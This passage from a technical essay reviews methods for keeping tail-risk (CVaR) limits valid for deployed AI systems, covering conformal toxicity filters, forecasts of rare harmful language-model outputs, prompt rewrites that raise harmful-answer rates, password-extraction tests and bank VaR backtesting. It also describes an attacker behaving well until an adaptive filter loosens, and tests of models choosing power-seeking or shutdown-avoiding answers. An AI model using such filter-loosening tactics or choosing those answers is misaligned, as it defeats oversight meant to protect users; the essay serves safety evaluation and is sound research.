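If failures are in fact independent, this protection makes the limits on individual deployments much stricter than necessary. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the CVaR of the independent total would be only about 4, so the limits would be more than 20 times as strict as they need to be. The individual budgets also have to shrink as the fleet grows. With 2,000 deployments, each one gets 0.05, so the first 1,000 have to be updated to use half their original budget.

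The ceiling also assumes that losses add up. Patients can go elsewhere if one hospital's system fails, but not if every hospital's system fails on the same day. Suppose a joint failure causes a loss of 3,000 instead of 1,000. The CVaR of the total is then 1,500, three times the sum of the individual CVaRs, because those came from deployments that failed alone.

Like the budget for irreversible harm, a fleet budget can show where prevention is necessary. If the shared fault comes from an update, the developer can send each update to 100 deployments first. As long as the fault appears before the other 900 receive the update, the loss is 100 instead of 1,000, and CVaR falls from 500 to 50. Staging updates doesn't work for a flaw that stays hidden until an attacker finds it a year later, when all 1,000 deployments have it.

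## Methods for keeping a limit valid, and how they did in tests

Most AI systems have a control that the developer can tighten or loosen, such as a filter on answers or a rule for when a person must approve an action. Statisticians have developed methods for setting such a control so that CVaR stays within a chosen limit. The simplest method relies on old data and doesn't account for change. Others correct for a change the developer can see, leave a safety margin for one they can't, or keep adjusting the setting as losses come in.

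### Fixing a filter on held-out data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a filter that blocks toxic answers from a language model. The loss is a human toxicity rating between 0 and 1. Human ratings cost too much to collect for every answer, so the filter uses scores from an automatic classifier and blocks any answer that scores above a cutoff. The method chooses the cutoff in four steps:

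1. Have the model write several answers to each prompt in a held-out set, and have people rate all of them.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep only the answers that score below it. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers kept. If the filter removes every answer, the model declines to respond and the loss is zero.
3. Calculate the CVaR of these losses across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
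4. Choose the highest cutoff at which CVaR plus the margin is within the budget, provided that the same is true of every lower cutoff.

Lowering the cutoff can only remove answers, so it never raises the loss. The limit holds even if the classifier often disagrees with people, because the losses in step 3 are human ratings. But with a poor classifier, the model has to write more answers before one passes. Conformal methods like this one choose a setting on held-out data and guarantee the result without assuming a particular shape for the loss distribution.

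In the test, Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered 10,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it. CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed within every target they tried, from 0.15 to 0.35, for tails ranging from the worst half of prompts to the worst tenth. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the "human" ratings in place of people, and a copy of it retrained on a skewed sample did the filtering. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also reports that a conformal method kept CVaR at its target on test data, in this case for decisions based on price forecasts.

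The guarantee is meant to hold with 95% confidence, but this level is exact only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. Chen and colleagues also tried two versions with guarantees for any number of prompts, and both were more conservative. With 6,000 prompts, one of them must allow for a sampling error of about 1.75 percentage points. That is about a sixth of a 10% tail but larger than an entire 1% tail, so this version would find no acceptable cutoff at β = 0.99.

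The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a similar approach to choose a chatbot's standing instructions, and its basic bounds need the same condition. The paper adds that a developer who uses a model through another company's servers must know that nobody has modified the model since its answers were rated. If the company updates the model without notice, the new version may not give the answers that were rated.

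### Re-weighting old losses

Chen and colleagues suggest importance weighting for prompts that differ from the held-out ones, but they did not test it. The method weights each old loss by its density ratio, so cases that have become more common count for more. It needs no new losses, which is useful because developers often see new inputs long before they learn how the runs turned out. They can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, convert its probabilities into density ratios, and recalculate CVaR from the old losses.

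Take the agent with a thousand test runs, and suppose that small firms supplied 20 of those runs but make up 8% of deployment. Each small-firm run now counts four times, and every other run counts about 0.94 times. The unweighted CVaR is $10,500 regardless of who suffered the five $20,000 losses, but the re-weighted figure depends on it heavily. (The table assumes that other customers suffered all the $1,000 losses.)

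| Large losses among the 20 small-firm runs | Re-weighted CVaR | Within $12,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,900 | Yes |
| One | $15,700 | No |
| Two | $20,000 | No |

One loss in a group of 20 runs therefore decides whether the agent passes. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. Here it is about 845 out of 1,000. That is high, but it is a summary of all the weights and doesn't show how few runs determine the tail.

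Importance weighting, like the bound based on the density ratio, cannot correct for a new model or for cases missing from the old data. For example, if no test run used a payment tool, the data contain no payment losses to weight more heavily.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out how weighting affects a guarantee on the average loss. They assume that the developer knows the density ratio and that it never exceeds some number W. The main error term grows in proportion to W, so a ratio of up to 4 can require 16 times as many runs for the same precision. The same kind of bound would be looser for CVaR, because the threshold formula turns CVaR into an average of numbers that can be 1/(1 − β) times as large as the losses. At β = 0.99, this would make the error term up to another 100 times larger.

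A developer can cap the largest weights to make the estimate steadier, but this biases the estimate because the cap undercounts the cases that have increased most. In practice the developer also has to estimate the ratio, and Aldirawi and colleagues leave a full guarantee for estimated ratios to future work.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that the standard guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the one they actually drew may give a setting with too much risk. Aldirawi and colleagues tested a standard conformal method on photographs, without any shift. Its average loss was close to the target of 0.33, but the loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits of the data. Noise in the test sets accounts for part of that, but a developer who gets only one split would probably want more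 margin.

### Leaving room for a shift nobody has seen

A robust limit requires CVaR to stay within the budget for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, called the radius, of the old one. The developer therefore doesn't need to know what the new distribution looks like. By the bound given earlier, the thousand-run agent passes if the radius is at most $15 per run. The radius is hard to choose. If it is too small, an ordinary shift can push CVaR over the budget, and if it is too large, hardly any useful system passes.

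Long (2025), in *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios*, proposes a way to choose it for investments, with β = 0.95. The method first generates a range of candidate portfolios. It then estimates each one's CVaR on later data, re-weighted towards the most recent conditions, and adds a margin for sampling error that allows for dependence between nearby days. If the result is over budget, the portfolio fails. If some budget is left over, the method converts it into a radius:

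radius = (1 − β) × (budget − estimated CVaR − margin) / concentration of the portfolio

Concentration is the length of the vector of portfolio weights, which is larger when the money is in fewer assets. Among the portfolios that pass, the method selects the one with the smallest radius. If none passes, or if weighting the data leaves too small an effective sample, it selects no portfolio.

The radius measures how much shift the budget can absorb, not how much shift is likely. Because the method prefers the smallest radius, it tends to choose a portfolio with little margin for shift, and protection then depends mainly on the re-weighting.

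Long tested the new method on simulated returns for eight assets, with 1,000 repetitions. In the shifted scenario, average returns fell, volatility rose by 70% and returns became more persistent from one period to the next. The new method's portfolios met their robust limit in 90% of repetitions, which was the target. The rate was 28% for an older method that used no weights and assumed independent data. Without a shift, the rates were 91% for the new method and 86% for the older one.

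The comparison favors the new method because each portfolio had to meet the limit at the radius set by its own method. Under the shift, the average radius was 0.016 for the older method and 0.010 for the new one, so the older method's portfolios had to pass a stricter test. They had less tail risk, with a CVaR of 0.041 compared with 0.046, but also a lower expected return.

With eight assets, the concentration measure is at least about 0.35, so by Long's formula the new method's worst-case CVaR should average at least 0.117, but the paper reports 0.092. The paper also describes the shift as affecting only the test data, so it is unclear how weights learned from earlier data could reflect it. These results are at best weak evidence that the method keeps real losses within a limit.

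### Adjusting the setting after every loss

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the toxicity filter team, presents a method that makes no assumption about how the future resembles the past. The setting can change after each round, which might be one prompt or one trading day. The method requires losses to lie between a known minimum and maximum, taken here as 0 and 1, and a setting safe enough to bring the loss to its minimum, such as declining to answer.

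The method keeps track of two numbers. One is the control setting, for example the filter's cutoff. The other is c, the trial threshold from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which acts as a running guess at VaR. In each round:

1. The system runs with the current setting, and the developer observes the loss.
2. The method calculates a score from the loss: score = c + (loss − c)⁺ / (1 − β).
3. It updates the setting: new setting = old setting − step size × (score − target). A score above the target tightens the filter, and one below the target loosens it.
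4. It updates c to the value that would have given the lowest total score over all losses so far, with a penalty that pulls c towards the middle of the range. The penalty matters less as rounds accumulate.

Suppose β = 0.85, the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and c is currently 0.05. A harmless answer has a score of 0.05, so the cutoff rises by 0.0025. An answer with a toxicity of 0.65 has a score of 4.05, so the cutoff falls by about 0.2, which takes 79 harmless answers to undo.

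At β = 0.99 the same toxic answer scores about 60, and the cutoff falls by 3, even though its useful range is 0 to 1. If the cutoff started at 0.5, the model would have to decline about 1,000 prompts in a row before the cutoff climbed back to zero, assuming c stayed the same. A smaller step size would reduce the drop, but the filter would react more slowly to a real change.

The method works because the setting depends on the total amount by which past scores have exceeded the target. It equals its starting value minus the step size times that total. If the total becomes too large, the setting drops below the bottom of its range and the system stops answering, which also stops the losses. The total therefore cannot keep growing at a steady rate.

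It remains to connect the scores with CVaR. If c never changed, the average score would be at least as large as the CVaR of the recorded losses, as the threshold formula guarantees. Since c does change, the average can fall slightly below CVaR, and Chen and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Putting the two parts together, they show that

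realised CVaR ≤ target + C/√T

where realised CVaR is the CVaR of all the losses so far, and C is a constant that depends on β, the target, the step size and the ranges. The result holds for any sequence of losses, even if an adversary sees the current setting before choosing what to do. Similar methods for the average loss have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which is much faster. The slower rate is the price of controlling a tail.

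### Toxic text and a share portfolio

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on toxicity in answers from Llama 3.2-3B, another small model from Meta. As in their earlier paper, one classifier stood in for the human raters and a retrained copy did the filtering. They set the target at 0.1 with β = 0.85, and compared the method with a fixed cutoff set with the 2025 method from the first 1,000 samples. The mix of candidate answers stayed the same in one sampling regime, gradually became more toxic in another, and became more toxic with sudden jumps and dips in the third.

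The adaptive method brought realised CVaR close to 0.1 in all three regimes, with larger fluctuations in the two that shifted. Its cutoff stayed fairly stable when the mix was constant and fell substantially as the answers became more toxic. The fixed cutoff was so low that CVaR stayed well below the target throughout, but it blocked many answers that the budget would have allowed. This is still a good result for a developer whose main worry is harm. The adaptive method's advantage here was that it kept the model more useful.

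The test was also easier than the theorem's worst case. The shifts followed a schedule and did not respond to the filter. Chen and colleagues made the mix more toxic by selecting answers that the filtering classifier scored higher, which a lower cutoff blocks most easily. A real attacker would look for toxic answers that the classifier scores as harmless. Chen and colleagues also discarded the first 100 rounds, when the method has the least data.

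The other experiment used a portfolio of American shares and ten-year Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. The method updated one setting daily, the fraction of the portfolio held in shares. The target was a CVaR of 0.01 at β = 0.85, meaning that losses on the worst 15% of days should average about 1%. CVaR over a rolling 180-day window stayed close to the target for most of the period and rose modestly after the dot-com crash, in 2008 and from 2020. The method sharply cut its shareholdings during the last two of these episodes and raised them again in calmer years.

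For comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the share allocation fixed at a level that had met the target over the first 1,000 days. According to the main text, this was overly cautious in both 1991–2001 and 2009–2018. But according to the appendix, the fixed allocation eventually exceeded the target in 1991–2001, and over the full 35 years its CVaR rose dramatically in 2008 and after the pandemic began. The fixed allocation was therefore mainly too cautious, but it also let losses grow during crises.

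An adaptive method can also be late in a crisis, because it tightens only after losses have occurred. In *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, Schmitt (2026) tested three older feedback methods on American shares from 2018 to 2024. The methods controlled VaR, not CVaR, and aimed for losses to exceed it on 1% of days. With a simple forecast based on the last 500 days, losses exceeded the limit set by a feedback method called ACI on 1.48% of all days and 2.29% of days in the most volatile fifth. On those volatile days, the rate was 1.14% for a method that gave more weight to recent data and 0.86% for one that also favoured days with similar volatility. These two methods set limits about 8% and 14% higher on average than ACI's, so a bank using either would have to hold more capital.

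The most volatile fifth contains only about 350 days, so these rates correspond to eight, four and three bad days. The difference is small, but Schmitt found the same ordering on average across sixteen other portfolios. When the underlying forecast already tracked volatility, all the methods kept losses on volatile days within the target rate, which suggests that a good forecast matters more than the correction. Schmitt did not test the method for CVaR, but it also tightens the limit only after losses occur.

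### How long the guarantee takes

The constant C can be very large. Chen and colleagues give an explicit bound on how far the average score can exceed the target after T rounds. The table shows when that bound falls below 0.1, for losses between 0 and 1, a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05.

| Tail level β | Rounds needed | Time at 100,000 runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 20,000 | Six days |
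| 0.90 | About 90,000 | Four weeks |
| 0.95 | About 1.2 million | One year |
| 0.99 | About 650 million | More than 500 years |

These figures are for the average score. The figures for CVaR differ somewhat but are similar in size. With a target of 0.1, an excess of 0.1 allows twice the intended tail loss. If the thousand-run agent can lose at most $100,000 in a run, an excess of 0.1 is $10,000 over a $12,000 budget.

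The number of rounds grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/(1 − β), so making the tail ten times thinner takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The proof may be much too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues also show that every method incurs some penalty from guessing c, and in the worst case that penalty stays above 0.1 for about 1,600 rounds at β = 0.99. The gap between 1,600 and 650 million rounds leaves a lot of room for a better proof or a better method.

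In the experiments, CVaR approached the target much faster than the bound requires. The 35 years of market data contain fewer than 9,000 trading days. After that many rounds, the bound for β = 0.85 still allows CVaR to exceed the target by about 16% of the range of possible losses. If daily results range from a 10% loss to a 10% gain, that is about three percentage points above a target of 1%. The proof therefore does not explain the fast convergence, and a developer can't count on the same speed elsewhere. All the reported experiments used β between 0.75 and 0.9, so they don't show how the method performs on the worst 1% of outcomes.

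Even after enough rounds, the guarantee applies to the whole record, not to any particular week. Over 100,000 rounds, a CVaR target of 0.1 at β = 0.99 allows 100 maximum losses, which could all happen on the same day. The method also reacts only after harm has occurred, so it is unsuitable for the irreversible losses discussed in the previous section.

Another problem is that the method pushes losses up toward the target as well as down toward it, so in a quiet period it keeps loosening the control until losses appear. With the settings from the toxicity example, and once c is close to zero, each harmless answer raises the cutoff by 0.005, so 200 harmless answers can take the filter from blocking everything to blocking almost nothing. An attacker could exploit this by behaving well until the filter has loosened and then attacking.

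A simple remedy would be to cap the setting at the level supported by a held-out test and let feedback adjust it only below that level. This should leave the upper limit on CVaR intact, because the proof still works if the setting is sometimes lower than the update rule requires. The system would be somewhat less useful in safe periods, but it would no longer relax beyond the tested level.

### Losses that arrive late or never

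The method assumes that the developer learns each loss before the next round. This is realistic for a share portfolio, whose value is known every day, but much less so for an AI agent. With the two-month reporting delay considered earlier, the method would count every payment as harmless until reports arrived, and could loosen its control completely within a few hundred runs.

Some feedback methods are designed for feedback that is late or incomplete. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers cases where losses arrive late and the operator can follow up only a limited number of cases at once, so some losses are never known. Its method chooses which cases to follow and for how long, as well as the control setting. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), a language model uses partial feedback from users on its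 answers to learn when to decline a question, even if an adversary chooses the questions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compares methods by the feedback they need, including some that learn the outcome of only a random share of rounds.

These methods control average losses or error rates. Extending them to CVaR is harder because a few missing losses can make up much of the tail. Suppose half of an agent's large losses go unreported, and large losses are rare enough to fill only part of the tail. The Rockafellar-Uryasev method would adjust the control until the CVaR of the reported losses matched the target, but the true CVaR would then be about twice the target.

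A company can avoid relying on reports by auditing a random sample of runs and scaling up the losses it finds to account for the runs it skipped. This removes the bias but leaves very little data on the tail. If the thousand-run agent did 1,000 runs a month and the company audited a tenth of them, it would find one of the $20,000 losses about every two months.

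## Experiments on rare failures of language models

The methods in the previous section rely on recorded losses, but a developer who tests a language model often has no serious failure on record, because the test contains a few thousand queries and the deployed model may get billions. Several experiments have checked whether a small test can still predict rare failures in deployment. Most of them only increase the number of queries, drawing them from the same distribution. Fewer have changed the kind of query, which is a harder test.

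### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's models on 100 to 1,000 queries and tried to predict how risky the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be. They measured a query's risk by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the harmful behaviour when it answers that query. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. The measure is useful even when the test contains no failures, because some queries come closer to causing one than others.

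The forecast is for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In the terms used here, that is the VaR of the elicitation probability at β = 1 − 1/n. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each one what share of all queries would score higher.
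3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one query in 90,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line at the far end of many distributions. If we write the elicitation probability as a negative power of ten, the line means that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and applying that factor repeatedly gives the other rows.

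| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.00000001 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 0.000001 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 0.00003 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 0.0004 | Forecast |
| One in 1 million | 0.003 | Forecast |

In this example, more than 90% of the average failure probability comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. A small test can badly underestimate CVaR because it rarely contains these queries.

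The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the test. If the elicitation probability of the one-in-1,000 query were about three times higher, a line through the two test points would give a probability about six times higher for the one-in-100,000 query.

Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of every harmful answer. Their straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal one.

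The forecast errors varied widely. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, and those extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic experiment. They sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would elicit that information more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the small test had made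 the bad choice more likely than not, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, only slightly lower than the log-normal method's 0.18.

All these models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the error figures may not hold for current ones. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a change in the number of queries, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

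### The same forecast on other models

The forecast did worse in a later test on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to eleven open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The test used about 85,600 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were labeled toxic in the dataset. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply began with an offensive word.

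With samples of 44 prompts, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend from small models to large ones. This is a harsh test, because 44 prompts is less than half the smallest sample Jones and colleagues used, and these ratios come from the worst deployment sizes. The result is still a warning that the error can change direction from one behaviour to another.

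Using more test prompts did not always make the forecasts more accurate. In a related analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, close with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes, including chance variation in the top ten scores and curvature in the true tail. Chance variation usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature can make the forecast wrong in either direction, because the true tail bends away from the line.

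The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would get about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and nothing in the test shows that it is too low. This can happen even if the distribution doesn't change.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

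Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries, but the number of times people ask the same query also matters, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries that used no tricks to get past the model's safeguards. A second model judged which answers were harmful. The table compares these samples with a single answer made of the model's most likely words.

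| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A small test can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more queries once the samples passed about 1,000 answers each.

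The right-hand column is not a failure rate. If each answer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, whatever the query, about 86% of queries would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The model's failure rate would still be only 0.02%, and with pass-or-fail losses its CVaR at β = 0.99 would be 0.02. Sampling more answers changes neither the failure rate nor the CVaR, but it makes observing a failure more likely.

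The judge's errors also accumulate. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of queries even if the model never failed. Given Olmo's 17.9%, the real error rate appears to be much lower, at most about one in 50,000 if errors are spread evenly over Olmo's answers. The judge could be less reliable on other models' answers, but judging errors are unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%.

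Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to the forecast of Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would reduce one source of error, but they wouldn't help with a kind of query that the test didn't include.

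### Asking it in different words

To see how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each. The rewrites generally kept the meaning and were not meant to defeat any safeguards, but they changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the estimates for two randomly chosen queries, both about demeaning or prejudiced attitudes, and for the most harmful of each query's 25 rewrites.

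| Model | First query, original | First query, worst rewrite | Second query, original | Second query, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 in a million | 0.14% | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 0.02% | 45% |

The comparison exaggerates the typical effect because it sets one original against the worst of 25 rewrites. Direct sampling cannot check the lowest estimates. But when Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner, so the large increases seem real.

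A tail limit can fail after a change this small. Suppose every user asks the second query in its original wording, and a harmful answer counts as a loss of 1. Llama-3.1-8B then has a CVaR of about 0.00001 at β = 0.99. If one user in 100 switches to the worst rewrite, CVaR rises to 0.28. A developer who sorted queries by topic would see no change. The earlier bound based on groups of users would cover this change only if the groups were as narrow as individual wordings.

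Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts for unseen queries. They pooled all 7,725 rewrites, put a random 30% in a test set and treated the other 70% as the deployment set. They used the test set to estimate the share F of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is below a threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is then 1 − F^n. These predictions agreed well with the deployment set.

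This result is good, but the change of scale was mild, since the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set. The experiment does not test a change of inputs, because the split was random and almost every original query had at least one rewrite in the test set. The deployment set therefore contained new wordings of questions already represented in the test set. A more demanding test would hold out every version of some questions, or use only the original wordings to predict the rewrites. Judging by the table, I would expect predictions from the original wordings alone to fail badly for some queries.

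Schwarzer and Niekum tested the effect of changing the inputs between testing and deployment. They gave a small language model a secret password and instructions never to reveal it, and each prompt was an attempt to extract it. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the forecast of the highest leak probability was typically off by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the test used only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment used four other kinds, the typical error rose to about 3.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

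They also prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by common overall measures, including the Wasserstein distance, and still differ by any chosen amount in the far tail. About two very risky queries per deployment are enough to create this difference. A developer who assumes that queries above any high score become at most ten times as common can allow for the change by forecasting for ten times as many queries as expected. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.0004 to 0.003. The developer still has to justify the factor of ten, and the forecast still has its ordinary errors.

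### Training a model to be predictable

If no forecast can account for what the test leaves out, one option is to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, used results on the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and adjusted the model to make the forecast more accurate.

A model can become more predictable by failing more often. In an early version without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore makes an adjustment for a prompt only if the adjustment would lower that prompt's risk.

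On seven passwords not used in training, the main version reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast was off by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, down from 1.8. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In another experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The main version reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform the task better.

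Whether this training works under new conditions depends on how different they are. It worked for new passwords and new grids of the same kind, and with forecasting methods not used in training. When the test contained only the mildest prompts, training reduced the typical miss from 3.7 orders of magnitude to about 0.7. But the training had used the same split between mild and harsher prompts, so the developer had anticipated this change and could sample it.

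The first attempts on real toxic prompts ruined the models, which then replied mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. After a gentler version that tries to change the model as little as possible, the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This version reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. None of the experiments tested changes that the training had not sampled, which are the changes developers most need help with.

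### Average cost as a guide to the worst episodes

Average cost is much easier to measure than the tail, but Tetteh and Fleming's study of simulated robots gives little support for estimating the tail from the average, because the ratio between them varied too much for any fixed multiplier to work. For two methods compared across eight tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth ranged from about the same as the overall average to 10.2 times as much. On one task in which robots push an object, the overall average was 20, within the budget of 25, while the worst tenth averaged 204.

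Retraining can also change the tail. One method was trained five times on a walking task, with only the random starting point changed between runs. It met the tail budget in four runs and missed it slightly in the fifth. With a standard method on a running task, the worst tenth of outcomes averaged 597 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 425. A CVaR measured on one trained version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the developer repeats the same procedure.

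Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in a navigation task while keeping the method and its settings the same. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight. The robot's task score barely changed, so someone who monitored only that score would have missed the increase. These figures come from a single training seed, and the result with two hazards did not fit the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

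Each of these CVaR estimates covers the worst 10% of episodes, so it averages only ten of the 100 episodes per trained robot. The robots are also far simpler than a language model with access to tools. But the study measures the quantity that a tail budget limits, which the language-model experiments mostly do not.

### How bad the failures are

The language-model experiments by Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Schwarzer and Niekum all measure how likely a failure is. CVaR also depends on how much each failure costs. These forecasts would be the same for two models that fail equally often, even if each failure cost $1,000 for one model and $1 million for the other.

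If no failure can cost more than $100,000, a failure rate of up to 0.12% keeps CVaR within a $12,000 budget at β = 0.99, by the earlier formula for rare failures. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. For rare failures, this means the estimated failure rate is off by about the same factor. A developer who allowed for an error of that size would need a forecast below one failure in 17,000 queries to stay within the budget, and this margin would not cover larger-than-average errors.

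The experiments do not show whether the severity of failures changes along with their probability. New prompt wording might make harmful answers more detailed as well as more frequent, and an agent with new permissions might do more damage each time it fails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) begins to address this question by examining how prompts and responses change as the severity threshold rises.

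Some of the data needed to test a tail limit may already exist. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scored each answer to a harmful query from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure. With more than 3 million scored answers per model, they could calculate CVaR from the full scores at β = 0.99, where the tail would contain about 31,000 answers. Repeating the calculation with rewritten queries would directly test whether a tail limit stays valid when the inputs change, though only for how harmful an answer looks to a judge. Testing a limit in dollars or injuries would require records of what people did with the answers.

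## What happened to tail limits in banking

Banks have a loss record of the kind the language-model experiments lack. Since the late 1990s, large banks have compared each day's trading result with a forecast of the loss they should rarely exceed, and supervisors have counted how often losses exceeded it. The record includes the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the market crash of March 2020, both of which changed the loss distribution abruptly. It mostly covers VaR, because regulators turned to CVaR late and few banks yet use it to set capital. But banks estimate both from past market data, so a change that makes one wrong usually makes the other wrong too.

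### How banks computed VaR

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied confidential daily records from five large American banks. Three of them used a standard method called historical simulation:

1. List the positions that the bank holds at the end of the day.
2. Take each past day in a chosen window, and work out what these positions would have gained or lost if prices and interest rates had moved as they did on that day.
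3. Sort the results. The loss that only 1% of them exceed is the VaR for tomorrow.

With this method, a change in the bank's holdings affects that evening's VaR, but a change in the market affects it only slowly. The five banks used windows of one to five years, with an average of three. After two months of turbulence, about 94% of the days in a three-year window are still calm. The banks also took about a month on average to add new market data.

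### The traffic-light test

Supervisors check banks' value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts with a test from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee is a group of banking supervisors that agrees common standards, which each country writes into its own rules. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. A correct 99% VaR should produce two or three exceptions a year. Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days.

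The bank must hold capital equal to a multiple of its VaR, and the multiple depends on the number of exceptions. It is 3 in the green zone (up to four exceptions), rises in steps from 3.40 to 3.85 in the yellow zone (five to nine), and is 4 in the red zone (ten or more). The Committee chose the steps to make up for the error in the forecast. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the bank's VaR on 2% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, a true 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the bank's figure, and 1.14 times 3 is about 3.4.

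The Committee's own probabilities show how little 250 days can establish.

| Share of days on which losses really exceed VaR | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a correct VaR) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
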